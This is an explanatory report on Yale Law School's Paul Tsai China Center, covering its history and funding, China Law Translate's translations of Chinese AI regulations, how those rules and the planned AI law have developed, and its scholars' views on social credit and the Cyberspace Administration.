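# Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center and Chinese AI regulation

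## What is the Paul Tsai China Center, and who funds and runs it?

The Paul Tsai China Center is a research center at Yale Law School that works on Chinese law and on relations between the United States and China. Paul Gewirtz, a professor of constitutional law at Yale, founded it in 1999 as the China Law Center and still directs it. People in AI policy know it mainly for its scholars' translations and explanations of the Chinese government's rules on algorithms, data and AI. Much of that work appears on China Law Translate, a free website that Jeremy Daum of the center started in 2013. People from the center also take part in unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts.

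The center took up AI late in its history. In its early years, it mostly helped Chinese judges, officials and professors redraft Chinese law, an approach that grew out of a minor agenda item at a 1997 summit.

### The summit agreement of 1997

Gewirtz took leave from Yale in 1997 and spent a year at the State Department as special representative for the Presidential Rule of Law Initiative (21st Century China Center, *Paul Gewirtz*). He had been arguing for some time that American diplomacy should pay more attention to other countries' legal systems, because better laws and courts would help with economic development, human rights and crime. China interested him most. President Jiang Zemin was due in Washington later that year, and summits force each side to find something to announce. Gewirtz (2003) recalls in *The U.S.-China Rule of Law Initiative* that the national security adviser sent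 him to Beijing within weeks of his arrival to see whether he could negotiate something.

The result was a passage in the joint statement that Clinton and Jiang issued in October 1997. The two governments planned exchanges of legal experts, training for judges and lawyers, and work on legal aid, administrative procedure, commercial law and arbitration. The Americans wanted the heading "Cooperation on the Rule of Law", but China refused, and it became "Cooperation in the Field of Law". Gewirtz wrote that the two sides had agreed on what to do but not on why. He explains that "rule of law" can mean anything from orderly procedure to a government that is itself subject to law, or even a list of substantive rights, and that the Chinese negotiators saw the phrase might suggest things their leaders did not accept. Chinese leaders had their own phrase, "ruling the country according to law", which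 leaves open whether the law also binds the rulers.

Gewirtz cared more about a different sentence, in which both governments affirmed that legal cooperation served their "interests and needs". A White House official wanted to cut it as rhetoric. Gewirtz fought to keep it because Jiang's written approval would let a Chinese reformer consult American lawyers with less fear of looking suspect. China also added a joint liaison group, whose Chinese side would answer to the Foreign Ministry. Gewirtz worried that it would become a clearing house that could block the bolder projects, including those of private groups unconnected to the summit. After months of negotiation, the two sides limited its role to guiding, facilitating and reporting back.

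Gewirtz argued that foreigners could help with legal reform in China, partly because the country was already serious about law. It had two law schools in 1979 and more than 200 twenty years later, and the number of lawyers had grown from under 3,000 to over 100,000. Its leaders had their own motives, including economic growth, control over wayward local officials, and memories of what the Cultural Revolution had done to many of them personally. Reformers inside the system wanted to know how other countries handled the same problems, and foreign experts could tell them if they saw themselves as assistants rather than saviors. Gewirtz limited this claim, writing that "all bets are off" in matters involving political dissidents and that police torture and arbitrary detention were all too frequent.

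In 1998, a reporter in Beijing asked Gewirtz how he would make sure he was not just helping the system hand out brutal punishments more efficiently. Gewirtz later described a case that partly supports this concern. In 1996, China changed its criminal procedure so that judges would receive less of the prosecution's file before a trial and be less likely to prejudge it. But defendants had been getting the same file, so they also received less of it. Because they had no other way to learn the evidence against them, they arguably ended up worse off.

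The initiative also had almost no money. Congress would not pay for legal work in China until 2002, when it appropriated $10 million for democracy and rule-of-law programs there. Some people called the initiative a failure for that reason. Gewirtz disagrees, though he is judging his own program. He points to the new activity by foundations and private groups after 1997, but admits that cause and effect are hard to sort out. He concluded that most of this work belonged outside government, because Chinese partners would be more open with private institutions and a diplomatic row would be less likely to derail the projects.

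### The early projects

Back at Yale, Gewirtz set up the China Law Center in 1999 with Jonathan Hecht, a scholar of Chinese law who had advised him at the State Department. They usually assembled a group of American specialists to work over a long period with a Chinese group drafting a law or a reform proposal. By 2003 the center was working with academics and a group at the national legislature on a law of criminal evidence, with the Shanghai courts on trial procedure, and with the Supreme People's Court on making judges more independent. Other projects dealt with business licensing, China's first tort law, and possible replacements for "reeducation through labor", a form of detention that Gewirtz counted among China's most serious human rights problems.

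Some of these efforts ended in legislation. China passed a licensing law in 2003 and a tort law in 2009, and it abolished reeducation through labor in 2013. It is unclear how much of the credit belongs to Yale, since the Chinese were also studying how Germany, Japan, Singapore and other countries handled these issues.

One early project was a fair credit reporting law, meant to support consumer lending and improve "social trust". It was related to the later social credit system, a set of government programs for recording and penalizing breaches of law and of obligations, which people abroad often mistake for a single score given to each citizen. Another early project dealt with public hearings and other ways for citizens to take part when agencies write rules. Twenty years later, public comment on draft rules is one of the main ways for anyone outside the Chinese government to see AI regulation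 as it is being developed.

### The money

In its first years, alumni gifts, grants and the law school funded the center. The largest early grant was $10 million in general support over five years from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a large American charity. ChinaCSR.com published the announcement as *US$10 Million Donation For The China Law Center Of Yale Law School* (2007).

In March 2016 the law school announced a gift three times that size, $30 million from Joseph Tsai, and renamed the center after his father. Paul Tsai was the first student from Taiwan to earn Yale's doctorate in law. According to *Yale receives $30m gift for China Center* (Welitzkin, 2016), he later helped write the policies behind Taiwan's economic growth, then founded a law firm there with his own father. Joseph Tsai, also a Yale law graduate, called the gift the most meaningful way to remember his father.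 Gewirtz told the student newspaper, the Yale Daily News, that the money would give the center "solid footing".

Joseph Tsai co-founded the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba and was its executive vice chairman when he made the gift. Alibaba builds the Qwen family of AI models, so the center's largest known donor made his fortune at a company that has to obey the rules the center's scholars interpret. Clark reports in *Major Gift Supports UC San Diego's 21st Century China Center* that the foundation Tsai runs with his wife, Clara, also supports that university's work on China.

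In February 2020, the Education Department opened an investigation into Yale's reporting of foreign money. Its letter to the university, published in the Federal Register's *Notice of Investigation and Record Requests* (2020), requested, among many other records, a list and copies of every foreign gift or contract that had substantially benefited the center since August 2013. It requested the same for two other Yale programs. Tipping the Scales' *Ivy League Law Schools Under Investigation*, citing Law.com, traced the investigation to Tsai's donation. The letter does not mention Tsai and gives a broader reason, that Yale appeared to have reported no foreign gifts or contracts at all for 2014 through 2017.

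Yale's spokeswoman conceded to the Yale Daily News that the university had missed the reports for those four years, discovered this in 2019 and filed them that November. She added that Yale accepts no restrictions on research or teaching from any funder. That same week, she made clear to the paper that she was also answering for the center, which is a unit of the law school.

The sharper criticism comes from the American right. Campus Reform's *Senior fellow at Yale's China center explains why Confucius Institutes should stay* describes an article by Jamie Horsley, a senior fellow at the center. Horsley argued that American universities should be able to keep well-managed Confucius Institutes, the Chinese-backed language programs on foreign campuses, though she granted that they raised "legitimate concerns" about academic freedom. The site mentioned Tsai's gift alongside her argument. It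 said it had asked her for comment, but it printed no reply.

The National Pulse's *Joe Biden's NatSec and China Policy Directors Served As Fellows* described the center as funded by the Chinese Communist Party. The only donation it identified came from Tsai, a private individual, and the rest of the charge relies on Alibaba's ties to the party. The article also listed visiting fellows and speakers from Chinese courts, ministries and universities, one of whom had sat on an expert panel for the Chinese air force. Most of these contacts are to be expected at a center founded to work with Chinese institutions. The most prominent former fellow named in the article, Jake Sullivan, became Biden's national security adviser and helped design the 2022 export controls on advanced chips for China, which is hard to reconcile with the article's insinuation of party influence.

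Neither article shows that Tsai or Alibaba changed anything a scholar at the center wrote. Yale's assurance doesn't rule out influence, though, because a donor can affect scholars' work without attaching conditions, for instance if they avoid certain subjects. The question of influence has become more awkward. AP reported that the Defense Department put Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026 and that the company sued to be removed.

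### From law reform to rivalry and technology

In 2007 the center described itself as a place for cooperative projects on Chinese legal reform. By 2016 its description also included improving Americans' understanding of China. The emphasis moved to policy in early 2018, when the center began a collaboration with the John L. Thornton China Center at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The Yale Alumni Magazine's *School Notes* (2018) announced joint research, a yearly symposium and two kinds of unofficial diplomacy: "Track 1.5" talks, which mix officials with private experts, and "Track 2" talks, which are for private experts only. Yale wanted a bigger presence in Washington. Gewirtz told the Yale Daily News that the partners would look for ways "to manage competition and advance cooperation" between the United States and China.

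Part of the explanation is probably that foreigners had less room to take part in Chinese law reform. Since 2017 a Chinese law has put foreign nonprofit groups under police supervision. Legal reform remained part of the center's mission. Heather Gerken, as dean of the law school, singled out the center's work when she spoke at Peking University on the school's first official visit to Asia in over two decades.

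The people whose work matters most for Chinese AI rules came to the subject from several directions:

- Jeremy Daum was a specialist in criminal procedure, particularly the treatment of juveniles and the mentally ill. In 2019 he was a senior fellow based in Beijing, with over a decade of legal reform projects in China behind him, according to re:publica's *Jeremy Daum*.
- Jamie Horsley writes on Chinese administrative law and government transparency. The Brookings Institution still listed her as a senior fellow of the center in November 2025.
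- Robert Williams arrived as a fellow in 2012 and became executive director in 2015, as his CV, the Brookings Institution's *Robert D. Williams* (2018), shows. He held that post in 2024.
- Susan Thornton, a retired diplomat, was acting assistant secretary of state for East Asia and the Pacific. She too was a senior fellow in November 2025.
- Samm Sacks studies Chinese data and cybersecurity policy, and has been a senior fellow at the center.
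- Karman Lucero, who has been a fellow there, works on law and technology.
- Darius Longarino has worked at the center on discrimination law and the rights of women and LGBTQ people in China.
- Changhao Wei, another fellow, founded NPC Observer, a website that follows China's national legislature.

### How Chinese rules rank

These scholars spend much of their time working out what kind of legal text they are reading, a question newcomers tend to skip. Laws rank just below the constitution and are passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee. They include the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Administrative regulations, issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, rank next. Departmental rules, issued by one or more central agencies, rank below those. Most of China's AI-specific rules are departmental rules, including the 2023 measures on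 generative AI.

A departmental rule is binding, but it may not contradict the laws and regulations that rank above it. Where no law or State Council regulation covers a matter, the only penalties agencies can set are warnings, public criticism and limited fines. They must base heavier penalties on a higher-ranking law or regulation, so a reader who looks only at the AI rule may underestimate what a company risks.

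Technical standards are not part of this ranking. They set engineering details, such as how large the label on an AI-generated image must be. Companies have to follow mandatory standards. Recommended ones are formally optional, but a company that ignores them may have trouble persuading a regulator that it has met the underlying rule.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the most important agency here and leads on rules for the internet, data and AI. It is both a government regulator and the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace. It often issues rules jointly with other bodies, such as the industry and public security ministries.

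Before finalizing a rule, the CAC or another agency normally publishes a draft and gives the public about 30 days to comment. The draft has no legal force, and the final text can differ a good deal, as it did for the generative AI rules between April and July 2023. Agencies seldom publish the comments they receive, so outsiders mostly have to compare the two versions line by line to find what changed and guess why.

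## How does China Law Translate work, and what do its translations show about China's AI rules?

Anyone who wants to compare a Chinese draft with the final rule, and doesn't read Chinese, needs both in English first. China Law Translate publishes many of them. When Daum started the site in 2013, the revised Criminal Procedure Law had 290 articles, and the top court, the top prosecutor's office and the police ministry had added another 1,632 on how to apply it. Daum said in China Law & Policy's *Do We Still Need to Translate China's Laws?* (2015) that his colleagues kept translating the same texts and rarely shared the results. (The blog that interviewed him also contributes to the site.)

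### The method

Transblawg's *Crowdsourced Chinese legal translation* (2013) reported that the site began with Transposh, a tool that lets both software and readers translate a blog. Daum described the method in 2015. The software splits each document into sentences. Without logging in, a reader can open the translation panel, click on a sentence and rewrite it, and every later visitor sees the new wording. Sentences that nobody has translated stay in Chinese. The software records every change, so the site can undo vandalism.

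When the interviewer asked how he guaranteed accuracy, Daum replied, "Oh, hah, I don't." He pointed out that any reader can correct a mistake. But only about 1% of visitors had ever opened the translation panel, so few people were in a position to correct one. The Living Library's *China Law Translate* reproduces the site's early description, which also warned that some texts were incomplete or "translated less than fluently".

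In The China Project's *How China's laws and social credit system actually work* (2022), Daum still described the site as wiki-style, but said it had few regular translators. The work requires knowledge of both Chinese and American law, and he had not realized how few people have it. The Wire China still described him as a contributing editor in March 2025. The posts with the AI rules carry only the site's name, so it is unclear how many people worked on each one, though it was probably a few specialists.

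China Law Translate works quickly. Its posts with the final rules on recommendation algorithms and generative AI are dated January 4, 2022 and July 13, 2023, the same dates as the Chinese government's web pages. A post can go up before its translation is complete, though, so the English may have taken longer.

### Who uses it

By 2015 the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the US Congress had all cited China Law Translate. Its busiest pages included draft laws on domestic violence and counterterrorism, which Daum thought others were unlikely to translate. About a fifth of the traffic came from people in China reading Chinese laws in Chinese. Daum guessed they found his pages easier to search.

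Several of the main English-language sources on Chinese AI policy now rely on China Law Translate. AGORA, a database of AI laws from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reproduces and credits the site's translations of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) and the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, links to the site's translation of draft rules on AI companions.

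DigiChina, a Stanford University project, makes its own translations and names the people responsible. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, printed the Chinese original below their English. DigiChina also asks specialists to explain texts, and in its *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), three of them commented on a draft the day the government released it. The editor of the 2023 translation still consulted China Law Translate's version. DigiChina also translated the draft deep synthesis rules in Creemers (2022), *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)*, but a note on that page refers readers to China Law Translate for the final text.

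CSET translates selected documents about technology and puts a short summary at the top of each. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a draft law by the Chinese scholars Zhang and Yang, is one example. China Law Translate covers much more of the legal system, including criminal procedure, labor and family law. This wider coverage helps readers understand China's AI rules because they constantly refer to other laws.

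### One clause in two translations

"Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for technology that generates or alters text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes, including deepfakes. Under Article 19 of the deep synthesis rules, providers must report to the government if their services could influence public opinion or mobilize people. China Law Translate's version uses the phrase "formalities for filing" for this requirement, while another translation, on the digital rights database CYRILLA, uses "registration".

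The Chinese word *bei'an* means something between "filing", which an English reader may think of as sending in a form, and "registration", which may suggest asking for permission. Under the earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, a company submits details of its service and a self-assessment of its algorithm. The CAC or one of its provincial counterparts then has 30 working days to issue a number, and refuses if the materials are incomplete.

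A more important difference is that in CYRILLA's version, companies must follow the procedure in the algorithm rules, while AGORA's copy of China Law Translate's text doesn't mention those rules. A reader of AGORA's copy would not know where to find the deadline or the list of documents.

The next sentence extends the duty to file. CYRILLA's version extends it only to companies that supply the underlying technology. China Law Translate's version extends it to "service providers and technical supporters", which, taken literally, would make every provider file, including those the previous sentence left out. CYRILLA's reading makes more sense and matches the Chinese.

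Readers of China Law Translate can fix mistakes like these in a minute, but their corrections don't update copies that other databases have already made.

### The AI rules in order

China has no single AI law. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026) describes a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators write narrow rules for particular technologies and rely on existing laws for the rest.

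The rules on algorithmic recommendations took effect in March 2022. As translated in AGORA's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), they require companies to let users switch off personalized recommendations and delete the tags used to profile them. They also bar companies from using shoppers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. When DigiChina asked her about the draft, Helen Toner of CSET doubted that control over tags would achieve much on an app like Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, because its recommendations depend on far more than tags.

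China Law Translate's version, which survives in part as Longterm Wiki's *Algorithm Recommendation Provisions*, includes "schedule decision-making" among the types of algorithm covered. AGORA's other translation uses the clearer phrase "dispatching and decision-making". Both phrases refer to the systems that assign jobs to workers such as food couriers. Another article protects these workers' pay and rest.

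The deep synthesis rules followed in January 2023. Providers must verify users' identities, review users' inputs and the tool's outputs, and label content that might mislead the public. If a tool can edit faces or voices, the provider must prompt its users to get consent from the people concerned.

The generative AI measures took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers need lawful sources of training data. If their services could influence public opinion, they must also pass a security assessment and file their algorithms.

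Rules on science and technology ethics review took effect in December 2023. Organizations doing ethically sensitive research in AI, medicine or the life sciences must set up a review committee. Outside experts check listed high-risk work a second time, including algorithms that can steer public opinion. In March 2026 the government issued separate measures on ethics review for AI, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

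A national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The framework, which is not binding, lists risks from AI and possible countermeasures. The committee's technical standards are more specific, for instance on how companies should check training data and test a model's answers.

The labeling measures and a mandatory national standard on how the labels should look took effect in September 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025).

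The newest rules cover services that simulate human personalities to offer lasting emotional interaction, such as AI companions. The CAC and four other departments issued them on April 10, 2026 (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*), and they took effect on July 15. Latham & Watkins lists requirements for safety assessments, measures against addiction, and extra protection for minors and elderly users. Ordinary customer service bots are exempt.

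The December 2025 draft of these rules had a more unusual requirement that a human take over the conversation if a user clearly brought up self-harm. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026), which cites Daum on this point, called the requirement "striking and logistically complicated".

China Law Translate has translated the algorithm, deep synthesis, generative AI and labeling rules, as well as the December 2025 draft rules on AI companions. It is unclear whether it has also translated the ethics measures, the safety framework or the final companion rules.

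The site also has English versions of the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Export Control Law. The first two are part of the stated legal basis for both the deep synthesis and generative AI rules. Under the Data Security Law, the government grades data by importance, and companies need approval before they give foreign courts or police data stored in China. The Export Control Law requires licenses to export listed goods, technologies and services. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026, so older translations may not include them.

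### How the generative AI rules changed

The CAC published a draft of the generative AI measures in April 2023 and the final version three months later. China Law Translate published a chart comparing the two and a post on the key changes. Longterm Wiki's *Generative AI Interim Measures* links to both. Most of the changes loosened the rules for companies, and four stand out.

The first is the scope. In Huang and colleagues' translation, the draft applied to "the research, development, and use of products with generative AI functions" and also to public services, so it seemed to cover a university lab building a model for its own use. The final text exempts organizations that don't offer their AI to the public, a change that Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* (2023) also noted. But the Chinese draft was more ambiguous than the English. It has no "and" before the part about public services,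 and is more naturally read as covering research, development and use only when the purpose was to serve the public. Someone comparing only the English versions could therefore mistake a clarification for a large reduction in scope.

Regulators also relaxed the duties on training data. The draft made companies responsible for the legality of all their data and required them to be able to ensure that it was true, accurate, objective and diverse. No company could guarantee this for text collected from the internet. The final version removed this strict liability, according to Longterm Wiki's *Library of Congress analysis*, and instead requires companies to take effective measures to improve the data.

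The final measures also dropped several duties toward users. Inside Privacy's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (2023) lists a ban on profiling users, a requirement to collect their real identities, and a three-month deadline for retraining a model after it produced prohibited content. Most chatbot providers still had to verify users' identities, however, because the deep synthesis rules already required it and their definition of deep synthesis includes question-and-answer systems.

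The last important changes concern penalties and foreign services. Zhang (2023) explains in *China*, written for the Library of Congress, that regulators dropped a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). The fine was never much of a threat to a large technology company, and the authorities can still impose penalties under higher-ranking laws. Regulators also added an article on services from outside mainland China that break Chinese rules, which lets the CAC have other bodies take "technical measures" against them, presumably blocking them.

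### A labeled video, step by step

OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026) argues that China's labeling rules, as written, go further in several respects than the European Union's transparency rules or American companies' voluntary commitments. One reason is that the Chinese rules impose duties on everyone who handles a file, including the user.

Suppose someone uses a Chinese AI service to make a realistic video of a person who doesn't exist, then exports it and posts it on a video platform. The service must add an explicit label, which viewers can easily notice. Article 4 lists the opening screen and the area around the player as places for it. It's hard to tell from the English whether one of these is enough, because AGORA's copy of the translation has "starting screens of at appropriate positions". Labels in the middle or at the end are optional. When the user exports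 the video, the file must contain the explicit label, so a notice on the service's website isn't enough.

Article 5 adds an implicit label, which most viewers will never see. The service writes it into the metadata, the descriptive information stored inside the file. The label includes the nature of the content, the provider's name or code, and a reference number. The government also encourages digital watermarks but does not require them.

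When the user posts the video, they must declare that AI made it. The platform has to check the metadata, and Article 6 sets out three possible notices:

- If the metadata identifies the video as AI-generated, the platform tells viewers that it is.
- If there is no such label but the user has declared the video, the platform tells viewers that it might be AI-generated.
- If there is no metadata label or declaration, but the platform detects an explicit label or other traces of AI, it tells viewers that it suspects the video is AI-generated.

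If a video loses its metadata label before it reaches the platform, it gets only the "might be" notice, even if the user declares that it is AI-generated. A video with no metadata label, no declaration and no detectable traces gets no notice at all. In the three listed cases, the platform also writes its own name or code and a reference number into the metadata, which should help the next platform that receives the file.

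Under Article 9, a service can provide a copy without the explicit label to users who want one, for example to use in a film, if its user agreement makes clear that the user is then responsible for labeling. The service must keep the relevant logs for at least six months.

The exception doesn't mention the implicit label, so the label apparently has to stay in the file. If the user then posts the clean copy, the platform should find the metadata and tell viewers that the video is AI-generated. The user could avoid this by stripping the metadata first, but Article 10 prohibits maliciously deleting labels. The logs could help investigators find out who asked for the clean copy, but the service may delete them after six months unless another rule requires it to keep them longer.

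## What do the center's scholars say about how China makes and enforces its rules?

Translations show what Chinese rules require. The center's scholars also make arguments about how officials write and apply those rules. The best known is Daum's argument about social credit.

### Social credit

The blog China Law & Policy interviewed Daum for *What's the T on China's Social Credit System?* (2018) and noted that the Western press was calling social credit "dystopian" and "Orwellian" and comparing it to the television series *Black Mirror*.

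In *Untrustworthy*, Daum replied to a scholar who had defined social credit by surveillance, scoring, and rewards and punishments for all sorts of everyday behavior. Daum said this definition matched neither Chinese law nor practice. The State Council's planning document for the system never mentions a citizen score, and he found none in any other high-level legal authority. He found three fairly separate programs: ordinary financial credit reporting, blacklists for people and companies that break the law, and a campaign to teach honesty. The system mostly gathers records the government already has, such as licenses and fines, under one identification number for each person or organization.

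The blacklists do the most damage. If the food safety regulator blacklists a company for selling tainted food, regulators in unrelated fields add their own penalties under agreements between the agencies. The company may have trouble getting permission to run a securities business, for example, or lose access to government contracts and subsidies. The ban on buying airplane tickets that foreign reports often mention comes almost entirely from a separate court list of people who refuse to carry out a valid judgment.

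A few dozen places have tried local social credit scores. Daum wrote that residents lose points for breaking legal obligations and that the consequences are tiny. A drunk driver has much more to fear from the criminal penalty than from a lower score. Most residents don't know the scores exist.

In 2021 the government published two draft lists for the social credit system, one of the data it could include and one of the penalties that could result. In *Far From a Panopticon, Social Credit Focuses on Legal Violations*, Daum (2021) took the lists as further evidence that social credit was mainly "a bureaucratic interface for existing legal and regulatory systems". The German think tank MERICS agrees on the main point, writing in *China’s Social Credit System in 2021* that there will be no unified score and that the original plan didn't include one.

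Daum's account of the local schemes is probably too simple, though. MERICS also describes pilot projects that used points to steer behavior beyond what the law required, before officials ended or restricted them. *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, from the Stanford research center SCCEI, describes city governments that collect data on residents' behavior and combine rewards with punishments. It also notes that one official aim is to extend oversight to areas "where legal tools fall short".

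The myth of a single score has influenced AI law. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that score people on their social behavior or personal characteristics if the score leads to harmful treatment that is in an unrelated context or out of proportion to what they did. The ban does not name China, but politicians and journalists often used China to explain it. China's blacklists do impose penalties in unrelated fields, but they are based on recorded violations, and officials don't need AI to run them. A European government could therefore probably copy much of the actual Chinese system without breaking this particular ban.

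Daum worries that if people treat an imaginary China as the worst case, anything milder at home will start to look acceptable. The myth also draws attention away from Xinjiang, where he accepts that reports have already confirmed fears about the state's use of technology.

The best reply to Daum is that the real system is harmful enough to cause concern. A human rights center at New York University (CHRGJ, 2021) also rejects the Black Mirror picture, but because it distracts from the dangers of the actual program. One offense can bring penalties from several agencies, and a mistake in one record can spread to all those agencies. A system that only enforces the law is still dangerous if nobody can effectively challenge the enforcement.

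Daum concedes much of this. He writes that China has no independent courts to check the police, and that Chinese lawyers still argue over how far the court blacklist's restrictions may go and how long they should last. He also asks whether the real problem is the laws being enforced, such as limits on speech. The legal scholar Chen examines what kind of legal act each assessment or punishment is. This matters because China's Administrative Punishment Law gives people procedural rights only if the measure counts as a punishment.

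A national law could settle some of these questions. The legislature's five-year plan, translated by NPC Observer (2023), includes a Social Credit Development Law and makes the State Council responsible for it. But the State Council left the law off its 2026 list of bills, which China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) translates in full.

### Public comment and the CAC

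Jamie Horsley asks what anyone can do if the CAC breaks its own rules. Her main example, in DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), is the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi. On July 2, 2021, two days after DiDi raised $4.4 billion on the New York Stock Exchange, the CAC opened a cybersecurity review of the company and stopped it from registering new users. Soon afterward, the CAC ordered app stores to remove DiDi's apps.

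When the CAC opened its review of DiDi, the rules in force did not clearly allow it to review a foreign share sale. Eight days later, it published draft rules that would require a review for many such sales. The DiDi review was supposed to take at most three and a half months but lasted over a year and ended in a $1.2 billion fine. The CAC listed many violations but withheld the full decision on national security grounds, so other companies couldn't learn exactly what DiDi had done wrong or why the review had begun.

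Horsley traces this freedom partly to the CAC's legal status. The CAC grew out of an office created in the propaganda system in 2011. Since 2018, the State Council has listed it as a body under the Communist Party's Central Committee, with one staff and two names. As a Party office, it can avoid many duties that apply to ordinary ministries. In 2022, Horsley found that it did not publish its budget, its internal structure, a yearly list of planned rules, or the annual report on information disclosure required of administrative agencies.

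It is also unclear whether anyone can sue the CAC. In 2019, a Harbin court held that the city's CAC branch was not an administrative body and so could not be a defendant. A Shanghai branch apparently accepted its role as a defendant the following year, though it won on other grounds. Horsley found no cases against the central CAC.

She even raises some doubt about whether the CAC's rules are departmental rules, because the Personal Information Protection Law refers to "CAC provisions" instead of using the usual term. This probably matters less for AI than for data exports, because ordinary ministries co-signed the main AI rules, including those on generative AI and AI companions.

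Public comment is one of the few ways to influence the CAC. Horsley grants that the CAC mostly behaves like a normal regulator when it writes rules. It publishes drafts, though sometimes for less than the usual 30 days, and collects responses both directly and through the justice ministry's website. The generative AI rules changed between the draft and the final text, but outsiders can't tell how much the public comments mattered because the CAC didn't publish them or explain its choices. The CAC issued the draft alone and the final version with six other bodies, which may have demanded the changes, or companies may have lobbied for them in private.

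The national legislature sometimes explains itself. Citizens can ask it to review whether lower-ranking rules conflict with higher ones, and they made a record 6,705 requests in 2025. Wei (2026) describes several successful requests in *2025 Recording & Review Report*. For instance, Shanghai repealed a rule that denied permanent residency to newcomers with any criminal record after the legislature's reviewers found that the rule was unnecessary and had no basis in national law.

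In another case, Chongqing had told its rail operators to follow local technical standards, although such standards are legally optional. The reviewers agreed that this could make the standards mandatory in practice and told the city to interpret its rule differently. Someone might make a similar objection if an AI regulator treated a recommended standard as binding. But none of the cases Wei describes involved the CAC, so it's hard to know whether the reviewers would be as willing to correct the agency.

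Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, worries more about weak enforcement than about a regulator that goes too far. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, she argues that China's AI rules have given the public little protection and have mainly signaled support for the industry. The two concerns are compatible, because a regulator that doesn't have to explain its decisions can be harsh with DiDi and lenient with AI companies, and can later reverse either approach.

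### The planned AI law

China has been planning a general AI law since 2023, and foreign observers have sometimes expected it too soon. Changhao Wei's NPC Observer explains how to read the government's legislative plans.

The State Council and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress both publish legislative plans. The State Council lists the bills its ministries are drafting, and the Standing Committee lists those it expects to review. Reading only one plan is risky. In May 2026, China IP Law Update noted that the trademark law was missing from the State Council's plan, then added a correction after Wei pointed out that it was in the legislature's plan.

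A bill's place in the legislature's five-year plan also indicates how likely it is to be reviewed. The September 2023 plan has 79 bills in Category I, which are fairly ready, and 51 in Category II, which need more work. The previous two legislatures reviewed about 75% of the Category I bills in their own plans and 25% of the Category II bills, according to NPC Observer (2023). AI isn't among the numbered bills in either category, but a paragraph at the end of Category I mentions its "healthy development" as one of several areas in which the legislature may take up extra bills. NPC Observer concluded that an AI bill would get the same priority as Category I bills, but that the legislature had not committed to considering one.

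The State Council's 2023 plan was more specific and included preparing a draft AI law, as Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) reported. The law appeared again in 2024. Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), a law firm's note to clients, stated that the government would submit the draft that year. The National Law Review wrote more cautiously that the draft was one of those "prepared to be submitted", which ministries are still working on and may not finish within the year.

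The legislature made AI legislation a "backup project" for 2024, a label for bills it probably won't review that year. Wei (February 2025) reported that the science ministry was leading the work and had produced only a "framework draft".

The plans then became vaguer. Wei (2025), in *March 2025*, notes that for 2025 the legislature promised only to "intensify research" on AI and other new fields. The State Council also dropped the AI law from its list. MLex's *China's top legislature charts deliberate path on AI, new tech legislation* (2025) links this caution to industry's calls for growth and to competition with the United States. That autumn, lawmakers took the smaller step of amending the Cybersecurity Law to address AI. Cao (2025), in *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI*, quotes a spokesman for the legislature who presented the amendment as a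 way to balance development and security.

In March 2026 the justice minister promised faster research on AI legislation (Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026)). The State Council went further in May, promising in the preface to its annual plan to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" on AI. But the plan lists 14 bills to submit and 28 more in preparation, and none is an AI law.

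The latest promise came on November 3, 2026, when Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's planning agency, said work would speed up on a "foundational, comprehensive" AI law. Wang also promised faster work on laws on data, computing power and algorithms, and on safety standards covering an AI system's whole life (Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026)). Three days later, the legislature finished a session in which it passed laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctica, among others, but did nothing on a domestic AI law. It did ratify an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China had proposed (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)).

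Wang's promise is stronger than the earlier talk of research, but the planning agency's spokesman had already promised in mid-2026 to speed up an AI law, according to 信報's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. Neither official gave a date, and the government has not published a draft. A law before the legislature's term ends in 2028 seems possible but far from certain. The next real evidence will be whether the legislature's 2027 plan schedules an AI bill for a first review.

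NPC Observer may publish less about that plan than it did about earlier ones. Wei wrote in spring 2026 that his fellowship at the center, which began in 2021, would end in July. He intended to keep running the website, but with slower reports and fewer long explanations.

Chinese scholars have written their own versions of an AI law, which readers abroad can easily mistake for official drafts. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, released a Model Law in August 2023. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, arranged the English translation, which Kwan Yee Ng and Jason Zhou edited and DigiChina published as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). DigiChina also asked several specialists to comment on the proposal in *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023).

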